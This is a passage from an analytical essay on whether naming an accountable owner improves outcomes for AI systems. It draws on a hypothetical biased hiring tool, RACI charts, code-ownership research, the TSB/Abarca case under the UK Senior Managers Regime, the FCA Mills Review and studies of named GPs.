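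The companies could fill the gap by attaching a shared chart to their contracts and splitting the retest into three tasks. The developer would be Accountable for giving notice of each update, the vendor for retesting the tool with the customer's real cut-off, and the logistics company for deciding whether to keep using it. This keeps the rule of one A per task. But the head of recruitment can't discipline the vendor's head of product, so the contract would have to specify what happens if the vendor skips the retest.

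Many companies would struggle even to list the rows of a RACI chart. IBM (2026) reported that 91% of respondents in a survey of enterprises didn't fully understand how their AI depended on different vendors, models and infrastructure. Some of them probably still know their main suppliers well. But companies are likely to know least about their suppliers' suppliers, and the hiring tool's problem came from one of those.

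### What people say about their roles

In *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, Engel and Duske (2025) developed a RACI chart from earlier research and interviews with nine leaders of AI governance at multinational companies. They recommend making top executives accountable while specialised AI staff do much of the work. Their study is useful evidence of what experienced people consider sensible, but it doesn't show that companies with such a chart have fewer failures. People who lead AI governance may also be inclined to think it needs more specialists.

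Bizzi attributes most of the governance failures it has seen to nobody naming a single Accountable person, but gives no figures. Looking only at failures can also mislead. If 80 of 100 failed projects had an important task that nobody owned, but so did 80 of 100 successful projects, those figures would give no reason to blame the missing owner. A better test would be to introduce RACI charts in some of a company's AI projects, chosen at random, and then count missed checks and the days it took to correct faults in every project.

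Older interviews show that unclear roles can stop people from acting. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. One said that raising a new problem such as algorithmic unfairness led to the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and some had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. One volunteer, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions.

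Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to be able to veto an AI system. RACI has no letter for a veto. Someone marked C can object to a launch, but the person marked A can go ahead anyway.

Roles seem clearer in more recent interviews. *Strategic Embedding of Responsible AI* (Tomminen, Leppäniemi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 44 senior professionals, held between February and December 2025. Their organisations used AI heavily or were moving their work onto digital systems. The interviewees described defined roles, documentation and human checks on AI output. One executive said the company was responsible for the result whether a human or an AI did the work. But another found it "a bit problematic" that outside partners handled parts of the process. The three charts in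 the warehouse case also fail at this boundary between a company and its partners.

These interviews don't show that roles became clearer after 2019, because the two groups of people were different. Senior staff may also describe their own arrangements too favourably. In Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of junior and mid-level employees agreed. Managers at the logistics company might similarly think they have defined the recruiter's role more clearly than she thinks they have.

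Responsibility can be hard to assign even within one company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes friction between a multinational's central standards and local conditions, especially over enforcement and autonomy. A responsibility chart from headquarters may have little effect on a subsidiary that makes its own decisions.

### How many companies have an owner?

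Most large companies say that an executive is accountable for AI. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey of 514 heads of security by IANS (a research company) and Artico Search (a recruiter). Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance.

The owner varied with company size. It was most often the head of security at companies with revenue below $1 billion (26%), and the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion (38%). At larger companies it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), just ahead of the chief information officer (18%), but only 73 respondents worked at these companies, so that lead is about three respondents. An executive accountable for AI governance in general may not know about a particular hiring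 tool, so these figures don't show how many AI systems have a named owner.

An accountable owner may not fully control the system. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Executives commonly lack full control, and this is less severe than the "nominal responsibility" that Nguyen and colleagues describe, where the person has no authority to intervene.

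IBM also reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, apparently compared with those that relied on manual governance, and used 16 times as many AI agents. If the 25% refers to total incidents, there were about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.05), which seems too large a difference to be due to the controls alone. If it refers to incidents per agent, these organisations had 12 times as many incidents in total. In both cases, the organisations probably also differed in the skill of their engineers, the difficulty of the tasks they gave agents, or other respects. IBM sells products for governing AI, and it did not compare systems with and without an owner.

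Organisations don't always change their policies after senior leaders learn of an AI incident. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year, but only 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may have fixed the system without needing a new policy.

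Wharton and GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 people at American companies. Companies with a designated chief AI officer reported strong returns on AI more often than those where an existing executive oversaw AI (58% against 24%). The officer may have helped, but a company that already makes money from AI can also justify creating the post more easily. Good returns also don't rule out harm. The hiring tool could save the logistics company a lot of money while ranking qualified older applicants around 200th.

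*The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, comes closest to an overall verdict. It compares chief AI officers, existing executives with wider duties, governance councils, and ownership by individual business units. BSI finds "little evidence" that any of these consistently outperforms the others or is best at preventing failures. It adds that a named person in control brings clarity, consistency and direction, but gives no data to support this.

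BSI sells training and certification for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard doesn't require a dedicated AI executive and can fit any of the four arrangements, so BSI loses nothing by not recommending one. It does have an interest in persuading companies that they need more formal governance.

Its figure of 24% of business leaders having an AI governance programme comes from BSI's own 2025 survey of more than 850 leaders in eight countries. Its footnotes cite a Foundry survey for the finding that 41% of organisations less than five years old had a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, compared with 63% of more established ones. That attribution may be a mistake, because the figures beside this finding look like a breakdown of BSI's own 24%.

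The AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 3,000 companies, found that 40% had a board or committee overseeing AI, but only 12% had policies on human oversight of AI systems. Many companies have evidently assigned oversight at the top without telling the people below how to supervise a system. None of the figures BSI cites shows whether companies that assign owners to AI systems have fewer failures.

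### When the AI is on the chart

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers and found that 23% worked at organisations that list AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. They also tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how carefully managers check its work.

Each manager reviewed five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. Some managers were told that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an AI employee had, and some that a human employee had. The documents were the same under each label, so any difference in the reviews should come from the label.

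Wiles and colleagues detected no effect on average, but they found one among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their charts. When the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", these managers caught 16% fewer errors, or roughly 37 in every 100 instead of 44. They also asked for additional review 44% more often, and assigned about nine percentage points less accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI.

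Because the labels were random, the experiment is better evidence of cause than the surveys. But an effect that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one in the whole sample, so the experiment needs repeating. The organisations that list AI agents also tend to be large and to work in technology or finance, so the charts may not be why their managers reacted differently.

A RACI chart could reasonably mark an AI system as R (responsible) for drafting a document or ranking CVs, but marking it as A (accountable) would leave nobody to question. Matthew Kropp, one of the study's co-authors, told Fortune (2026), "Some human person has to be responsible for that process." Wiles and colleagues suggest assigning a responsible person to every agent and setting review standards so that managers check the work themselves instead of asking for another review. The experiment didn't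 test either remedy.

### People who own code

Researchers can study ownership more precisely in ordinary software, because programmers' tools record who changed which file. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) used such records to study Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!*. For each component, they measured "ownership" as the share of changes made by its top contributor, and counted the "minor contributors", who each made less than 5% of the changes.

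The two measures can point in different directions, as they do for these invented components with 100 changes each:

| Component | Who made the changes | Ownership | Minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date reader | One engineer made 80, another 12, and four others 2 each | 80% | 4 |
| Score calculator | One engineer made 40, and two others 30 each | 40% | 0 |

Bird and colleagues found that components with more minor contributors had more failures before and after release, while those with higher ownership tended to have fewer. The number of minor contributors was still associated with failures after the researchers controlled for each component's size, complexity and amount of code change. They recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully.

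Later studies only partly agree. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, found at best a weak relationship between ownership and bugs in seven open-source projects. A component's size seemed to matter much more than its ownership. But Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, confirmed the link in four Microsoft products, this time for individual files and folders. When they used ownership measures to predict which files had bugs, typically about 74% of the files they flagged had one, but they flagged only about 38% of all files with bugs.

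The findings may disagree because a few people do most of the work in many open-source projects, so ownership varies less between components. These measures may also miss some contributions, such as code review. *Revisiting Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, and found that between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a component had only reviewed other people's changes to it. Components were more likely to have defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

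None of these studies shows that giving a component an owner would make it more reliable. A difficult component may need many contributors and also fail often. Engineers from other teams may also step in to repair a component that keeps breaking. Such repairs could explain some of the link with failures before release, but are less likely to explain failures that appeared only afterwards. To separate these possibilities, a company would have to change who owned some components and compare the results, as some organisations outside software have done with other kinds of work.

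These studies also define "owner" differently from a named-owner requirement. In the studies' sense, the owner of the date reader is whoever changed it most, even if no manager appointed her and nobody can question her about it. The logistics company's head of recruitment has written no code, so her ownership score for her own hiring tool would be zero. The findings therefore support having someone who knows a component well more strongly than they support having someone who is accountable for it.

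Still, the advice about reviewing minor contributors' changes suits the warehouse case, because the developer's engineers were much like programmers from another team editing an unfamiliar component.

### What product owners control

A product owner decides what a piece of software should do and in what order a team builds it. The role comes from Scrum, a method in which teams work in short periods called sprints. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) makes the product owner accountable for maximising the product's value and requires the role to be held by one person, not a committee. The product owner manages the list of planned work and is the only person who can cancel a sprint.

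With these powers, a product owner at the vendor could have put an age test at the top of the list in March. But the guide defines the role in terms of value and includes no separate duty to prevent harm to people outside the company. The older applicants aren't the vendor's customers, so a product owner might see little value in an age test unless employers asked for it or the law required it.

Large companies don't always have a single product owner either. Bass (2015), in *How Product Owner Teams Scale Agile Methods to Large Distributed Enterprises*, interviewed 46 practitioners at eight companies and found that product owners had formed teams with nine functions, including setting priorities, approving releases and assessing risk. Dividing the job may be unavoidable on a big project, but it again raises the question of who owns each task. Assessing risks to a project's delivery also differs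 from assessing the risks an AI system poses to people such as job applicants.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, interviewed 25 product managers, whose work overlaps with that of product owners, and surveyed 300 people in similar roles. Many were unsure what responsible use meant, lacked clear incentives for it, and assumed that other teams were handling the ethical questions. In a related finding, Rakova and colleagues reported that interviewees in product teams often had to describe their work on fairness in terms of clicks or new users. Most of the people they interviewed said that their organisations judged them on work that brought in revenue.

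If a company added preventing harm to the product owner's duties, those duties would conflict, as the Minerals Management Service's did. It would make more sense for the product owner to be Accountable for fitting the age test into the team's schedule, and for someone with no sales target to be Accountable for deciding whether the tool has passed.

### Model owners in banks

Banks have a version of this division. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on statistical models, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Under SR 11-7, a model's owner was generally the business unit that used it. The owner was accountable for the model's use and performance, and had to make sure that the model had been validated and to identify any changes promptly.

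Under the guidance, people who hadn't developed the model and had no stake in whether it passed were supposed to do much of the validation. They needed enough expertise to criticise the model and enough influence to get problems fixed. This comes close to Thompson's idea of independent overseers, and it gives the owner someone to answer to inside the bank. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, also expect a senior manager to take responsibility for the whole framework. These documents set out what regulators expect, but they don't show that model owners reduce failures.

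The American guidance also covered models that banks bought from vendors. A bank was supposed to ask the vendor for evidence that the model worked, and to keep monitoring the results itself. If the logistics company had followed similar rules, its chart would have had a row for "retest after the developer's update", with a person marked A for accountable.

The guidance noted that when a vendor keeps its code secret, a bank may have to rely more on testing how the model responds to different inputs. The logistics company could similarly run the same 100 old CVs through the tool every Monday and compare the rankings with the previous week's. This check would have revealed the March update even if nobody had announced it.

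## What happened when a bank executive was punished for a supplier's failure?

A model owner in an American bank answers mainly to other people in the bank. Senior managers in British banks also answer personally to regulators, under rules called the Senior Managers Regime. In 2023 a regulator used these rules to fine Carlos Abarca, a former executive of the British bank TSB, for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances. The failure involved ordinary banking software, not AI, but like the logistics company's head of recruitment, he was answerable for a system that another company had built using parts from companies TSB had no contract with.

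### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime, which came into force for banks in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the safety and soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers. They define a list of senior management functions, such as chief executive. A catch-all function covers the most senior person in charge of a business area who holds no other function. Abarca held this function as TSB's chief information officer.

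The firm chooses someone for each function and applies to the regulators for approval. The application includes a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what that person will answer for. Once approved, the manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' rules. The regulators can fine managers who don't, or bar them from senior posts.

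The "reasonable steps" standard applies to an executive's precautions, not to outcomes. If two banks' systems crash after one head of technology tested the system and the other ignored three warnings, only the second has broken the rule. This makes the regime much fairer than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose, under which a general could face punishment even if she had taken every precaution.

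The regime therefore identifies a responsible manager and gives them a duty, and they can be penalised for failing in it. It relies on the manager's seniority to give them the powers they need to carry out that duty. This is reasonable for a member of a bank's executive committee, but it wouldn't be for most people who run a hiring tool.

### TSB changes its computers

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, and could have done so until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to build, test and run the new platform. SABIS used 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contract with them for this work.

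According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) against Abarca, he had run the Spanish part of SABIS before joining TSB in October 2015. His Statement of Responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him owner of the risk that the move would destabilise the bank's systems.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and TSB took at least eight months to resolve it fully. Going back to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible after the switch.

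### "We feel comfortable"

TSB had some warning. It had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and every move had run into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. That month, in a report to the board, the chief risk officer raised the concern that TSB still didn't understand the risks it faced from SABIS and its suppliers.

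On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm they were ready. Three replied within a day. SABIS then wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. All but one of these confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

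The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not SABIS's letter. A single paragraph of the memorandum, written by Abarca, dealt with SABIS's readiness. He wrote that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on.

The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. He hadn't ensured that the bank formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems. He also hadn't obtained enough evidence that SABIS and its critical suppliers were ready, or that SABIS was managing those suppliers well. The PRA described the confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". He knew that some tests were unfinished, but he didn't ask for an updated letter before the final decision.

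Anyone who buys AI would benefit from distinguishing expectations from facts. "We are confident that the new model will treat all age groups fairly" is an expectation. "On 6 March we ran 2,000 CVs through the new model, and here are the selection rates for each age group" is a claim about something the vendor has done, and the head of recruitment can ask to see the CVs.

### The penalty

The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. It took off 30% because he agreed to settle, leaving £81,620. The PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

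The PRA issued the notice on 13 April 2023, almost five years after the failure and more than three and a half years after he left his post. The two regulators had already fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. The PRA's share was £18.9 million, also after a 30% reduction for settling.

The PRA could not similarly punish managers at SABIS for their work there, because the regime covers managers of regulated financial firms and SABIS was a contractor. Under their contract, SABIS was responsible to TSB for its own work and its subcontractors' work, so it was up to TSB to bring any claim against it. The regulators' case therefore addressed the bank's and its executive's own failings, but not the company that built and tested the platform.

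### How the case does on the four tests

The regime produced a good explanation of the failure, but slowly. The PRA had the power to investigate, and it published a detailed account of who knew what and when. Customers who couldn't use their accounts in April 2018 had to wait until the end of 2022 for the findings on the bank, and a few months longer for those on Abarca. No tribunal tested the findings against him because he settled, and the 30% discount for settling gave him a reason not to contest them.

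I think the PRA was fair to blame Abarca, because it faulted him for specific omissions within his job, and he had the seniority and experience to know better. In his favour, he had already helped to postpone the move once, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had intended to go ahead only when they were ready. The notice doesn't establish how much blame others deserve. The board, for instance, accepted one paragraph about its most important supplier, and nothing in the PRA's reasoning implies that Abarca's fault excuses the board's.

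Abarca had to pay the fine to the PRA, so it did not compensate customers. Divided among 1.9 million customers, it would have come to about four pence each. TSB separately paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

Prevention is harder to judge. Abarca had the duty to check SABIS and considerable power to delay the move, so the case passes this test on paper, but the platform still failed. The direct causes were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but this doesn't show that a tougher letter to SABIS would have uncovered those problems in time. More evidence might have persuaded the board to wait, or SABIS might have improved its paperwork without changing the platform.

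### What carries over to AI

The TSB case most resembles the logistics company's in its supply chain. TSB could see SABIS but not most of the companies behind it, just as the logistics company can see its vendor but not the developer. The PRA held that a manager can't outsource this responsibility, and that a well-drafted contract isn't enough unless the bank supervises the supplier. Problems during early, limited use are also a reason to reassess a supplier, whether the product is a banking platform or a hiring tool.

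TSB's move had a date, a board meeting and a decision to go ahead, so there was an obvious moment to demand evidence. The hiring tool, by contrast, changed through an update nobody at the logistics company knew about, so its manager would have to rely on regular tests.

TSB's failure was also obvious within hours because customers couldn't reach their money. A tool that ranks older applicants around 200th keeps working normally, and the rejected applicants can't see the ranking, so a regulator might never open an investigation.

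Finally, Abarca had far more influence over SABIS than most buyers have over an AI developer. His bank and SABIS belonged to the same group, and he used to run part of SABIS. A small employer that asks a large developer for test results may get no reply. Reasonable steps for that employer might be to run its own tests or to stop using the product for important decisions.

### Many investigations, few penalties

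Abarca's case is unusual because regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms* (2021) counted 54 FCA investigations between 2016 and mid-November 2021. Two had led to a penalty, and nearly two-thirds were unresolved. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* (2024) reported 68 investigations since 2017 and final notices for two people. Both counts cover only the FCA, so they exclude Abarca's fine.

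Penalties are rare on any count, though the counts don't agree exactly. For 2018, the FCA reported eight new investigations in one reply to a freedom of information request, while Financial Reporter's account implies at least 13.

More recent figures separate senior managers from other staff. The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the part of 2024 that its reply covered. At that time, 23 were still open. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) reported that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in two cases involving senior managers and closed 28 without taking action.

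If a manager under investigation has a 2 in 30 chance of a penalty, and the penalty is the same share of income as Abarca's (about 10.5% of a year's pay), the expected fine is about 0.7% of a year's pay, or roughly £5,400 for someone on his salary. That is a weak deterrent on its own. But years under investigation can damage a career more than the fine does, and losing the right to hold a senior post would be a far greater loss.

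A low number of penalties doesn't show that the regime has failed. Managers may be taking more care because they know their names are on file, leaving fewer breaches to punish. Some closed cases presumably involved managers who had taken reasonable steps. The standard may also be too hard to enforce, or regulators may lack the will. Enforcement figures aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because they don't show whether naming managers has reduced failures at banks.

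### The government is making the regime lighter

Firms have complained more about paperwork than about fines. They particularly objected to delays in approving managers, but HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) reported that regulators had cleared the backlog and were handling almost all applications within the three-month limit.

The first changes, which took effect in April and July 2026, were mostly minor, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in May would go further. It would cut the time limit for approvals to two months and allow regulators to require only notification of appointments to some functions. It would also remove Statements of Responsibilities from the statute, leaving regulators to decide when to require them and in what form. In July, Simmons & Simmons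 expected a consultation on the detailed rules before the end of the year.

Simmons & Simmons sees a case for requiring only notification for the catch-all function, which Abarca held and which may well cover a bank's head of technology. The firm advises companies on the regime and encourages them to lobby for lighter rules, so its preference isn't surprising.

Loosening the approval of executives seems less worrying than weakening the records of their responsibilities. Pre-approval might not have stopped Abarca's appointment, since he had plenty of relevant experience. But the PRA relied on written records of his responsibilities to establish what he should have done. Without them, he could have argued that supervising SABIS was someone else's job.

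### When the AI acts and a manager watches

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. In July 2026, he concluded in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) that the Senior Managers Regime still applies. He received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. He also didn't recommend a new senior manager role for AI (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*).

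Existing roles already cover AI to some extent. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* places AI within the responsibilities of the executives in charge of operations and risk, while other senior managers answer for its use in their own areas. The head of lending therefore can't treat a biased lending model as the AI department's problem. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that many people may be involved, so one of the first difficulties is working out which senior managers are responsible.

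Mills describes five levels of autonomy and judges how well the regime works at each. The loan examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Human's role | Example | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An officer asks the AI to summarise a loan application | Effectively |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the AI assess the application together | Effectively |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI recommends a refusal and the officer decides | Effectively, but the officer may need to challenge the AI's output |
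| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares the refusal and the officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer | The AI refuses loans within set limits and the officer monitors the results | Under pressure, because meaningful control is hard to prove |

One tool can operate at two levels at once. In the warehouse case, the recruiter reads the top 40 CVs and decides whom to interview, which is level 3. Nobody reads the other 560 CVs or approves those rejections, so for those applicants the tool is effectively at level 5. The description "AI recommends, human decides" would be accurate for only 40 of the 600 applicants.

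At level 5, reasonable steps can't mean checking each decision. If a bank's AI decides 10,000 loan applications a day, an officer who spends five minutes on each could review 96 in an eight-hour day, or about 1%. The senior manager would have to take other precautions, such as limiting what the AI may decide, testing it on past applications, and setting up an alarm for sudden rises in refusals for one group.

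Mills recommends that the FCA expect precautions like these, including tests that continue after launch and controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. He warns that the regulator may not be able to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible person may not have meaningful control, and cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci on responsibility gaps. He thinks better assurance tools and less opaque models could narrow these gaps.

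He also writes that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes", even when they cannot directly control parts of a model's behaviour. This needs qualifying for individuals, because the regime judges the precautions a manager took. If a supplier secretly changes a model and a manager's well-designed weekly test misses the change, fining the manager would be unfair.

### Has the guidance arrived?

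Mills reported that firms wanted clearer guidance on what reasonable steps require when AI acts with less human approval. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already recommended in early 2026 that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance on AI by the end of the year, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice in three areas, one of which is governance and accountability. *What is the FCA Mills Review?*, by Curvestone AI, a company that sells compliance software, quotes the FCA as writing that the examples "do not create new requirements". Good practice included keeping records of prompts, outputs, model versions and decisions to escalate a problem. Poor practice included adding governance only after a system was in use and failing to adapt monitoring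 as the system changed.

By that standard, failing to repeat the age test in the warehouse case was poor practice. The FCA also wants to hear about problems sooner. According to Curvestone AI, Rusu (2026) argued in a speech on the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, that major incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

The FCA's published guidance may not be what managers wanted. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that it does little to clarify what regulators expect, in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A few days later, the FCA reminded firms that obligations for AI agents stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The reminder makes clear that managers are accountable but doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

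A detailed checklist would give managers more certainty, but it would go out of date quickly, and a manager could complete it without asking whether the system was safe. Worked examples might be a better compromise. The FCA could describe a level 5 lending system, list what its senior manager did before and after a supplier's update, and explain whether those steps were reasonable.

### Three names for one system

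GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI governance products, cites a 2024 survey by the regulators in which 84% of British financial firms said they had an accountable person for AI. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. The firms gave these answers before many of them began using agents, and the answers don't show whether any of those named could stop a system.

Having several accountable owners needn't be a problem if the firm records what each one is responsible for. TSB divided responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules between two senior managers, but its records assigned the relationship with SABIS to Abarca.

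## Has naming an owner improved results where it has been measured?

No company seems to have published a comparison of similar AI systems with and without an owner. The closest evidence comes from experiments and from studies of family doctors, company accounts and government projects. Most of these measure whether people did a job better, so they are better evidence on whether an owner helps prevent problems than on whether one helps explain them, assign blame or repair the damage.

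### A named doctor at 75

In April 2014 the National Health Service in England began requiring medical practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a "named accountable GP" (general practitioner, or family doctor). English patients register with a practice and may see a different doctor there each time. The policy aimed to give older patients more personal care and keep them out of hospital.

The rule giving patients a named GP from age 75 started everywhere at once, so there were no practices without it for comparison. Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016), in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, instead used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change at a cutoff, in this case the age limit. People's health rarely changes much on their 75th birthday, so if the rule had an effect, a graph of patients' care against their age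 should show a step at 75.

The study used records for 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 at 200 practices and left out those aged exactly 75. The share of patients with a named GP rose from 3.5% to 79.8% at the age limit. Since that rise is 76 percentage points rather than 100, a change of 0.02 in an outcome at that limit would imply an effect of about 0.026 (0.02 ÷ 0.76) on the patients who got a named GP because of the rule.

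The main outcome was continuity of care, measured as the share of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor they saw most. The Health Foundation, whose analysts did the study, gives the example of a patient who saw one doctor in three contacts out of five and would score 0.6. The estimated effect over nine months was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Even the top of that range would mean only one more contact in 50 with the usual doctor. Barker and colleagues also found no significant change in the number of GP contacts or referrals to specialists. Cholesterol tests did drop slightly at 75, but the drop predated the rule, so other things can change at that age too.

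This evidence is strong, but it applies only to people close to 75 and doesn't cover patients' satisfaction or hospital admissions. The Department of Health objected that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. The department had extended the right to a named GP to patients of all ages in April 2015, before the results came out.

*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) answers part of the objection with a longer study, which followed patients for two years before and two years after the rule began. On a different scale from 0 to 1, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients over 75 and from 0.422 to 0.397 among younger ones, and the two falls did not differ significantly. Emergency hospital admissions rose more among the older group, but the named GPs probably didn't cause that,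 since four more years of age matter more at 80 than at 68. This comparison is weaker than the one at the age limit because the younger patients began to get named GPs in the second year.

### Why the name changed so little

Under the rule, practices mostly told patients something that pract

computers already recorded. Until 2004, patients had registered with an individual GP, and Tammes and colleagues point out that most were still nominally on one doctor's list. Practices didn't have to ask patients which doctor they preferred, but they had to make a reasonable effort to accommodate a preference if a patient stated one. The rule also didn't guarantee an appointment with the named GP, who might work part-time or be fully booked. One patient said in *A paradox of problems in accessing general practice*, "you're allocated a name, but you don't see that person".

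*Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care* (Ellegård, Anell and Kjellsson, 2024) studied 66,063 patients after the diagnosis of their first chronic illness. Those with a named GP made 48% of their GP visits to their usual doctor, compared with 46% for the others. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar patients within the same practice. Practices that give patients a named GP evidently differ in other ways, and the effect of those differences can easily be mistaken for an effect of naming a GP.

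Two Finnish health centres had better results after assigning every resident a named GP for non-urgent care. Tuira, in the city of Oulu, and Pudasjärvi, a rural municipality, made the change in 2022 and 2023, and the GP's name appeared on screen when staff booked an appointment. Tuompo, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Sustaining named GP continuity requires organisational change*, looked at patients with at least two non-urgent visits in each of the periods compared. The average share of visits with the named GP rose from 21% to 35% in Tuira and from 8% to 16% in Pudasjärvi.

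Tuompo and colleagues nevertheless call the scheme "largely nominal" in Pudasjärvi. Only 40% of the named GPs' non-urgent consultations there were with their own patients, against 87% in Tuira. Patients in Pudasjärvi increasingly saw the same doctor repeatedly, but often not their named GP. The gains at both centres were larger for GPs who were regularly present, and Tuira's booking staff seem to have sent patients to the right doctor more reliably. The study covered only two centres and had no outside comparison group, so it only suggests that the booking system and the doctors' hours mattered more than naming a GP.

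The logistics company could make the same mistake if it gave applicants the name of its head of recruitment but the vendor sent its update notices to the IT department. She would be in much the same position as a named GP whose patients keep getting appointments with someone else.

### Chief executives sign the accounts

American chief executives who sign false accounts face penalties, whereas a GP whose patients see other doctors faces no obvious one. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the information in their company's quarterly and annual reports. The rule implementing this section also requires companies to maintain and regularly evaluate the procedures that produce the information, according to GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and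 Annual Reports*.

The effect of the signature is therefore hard to isolate. If accounts improved after 2002, the reason could have been the executives' fear of punishment or the new procedures. The same Act also gave boards more duties and, in section 404, required companies to have outside experts review their internal controls. Scandals had also made investors and journalists more suspicious. Since the signature rule covered both large and small public companies, researchers can't easily find similar American companies that went through the other changes but were exempt from the rule.

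Section 404 is easier to study because it exempted small companies, those with less than $75 million of shares in the hands of outside investors. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, compared 84 companies on either side of this limit that had to correct their published earnings. They counted how many replaced their chief executive within a year:

| Companies | Before the Act | After the Act |
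|---|---|---|
| Exempt from section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

After adjusting for differences such as size and the seriousness of the error, Pozner and colleagues report that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive, while companies subject to the stricter rules became 26% less likely. They suggest that the 
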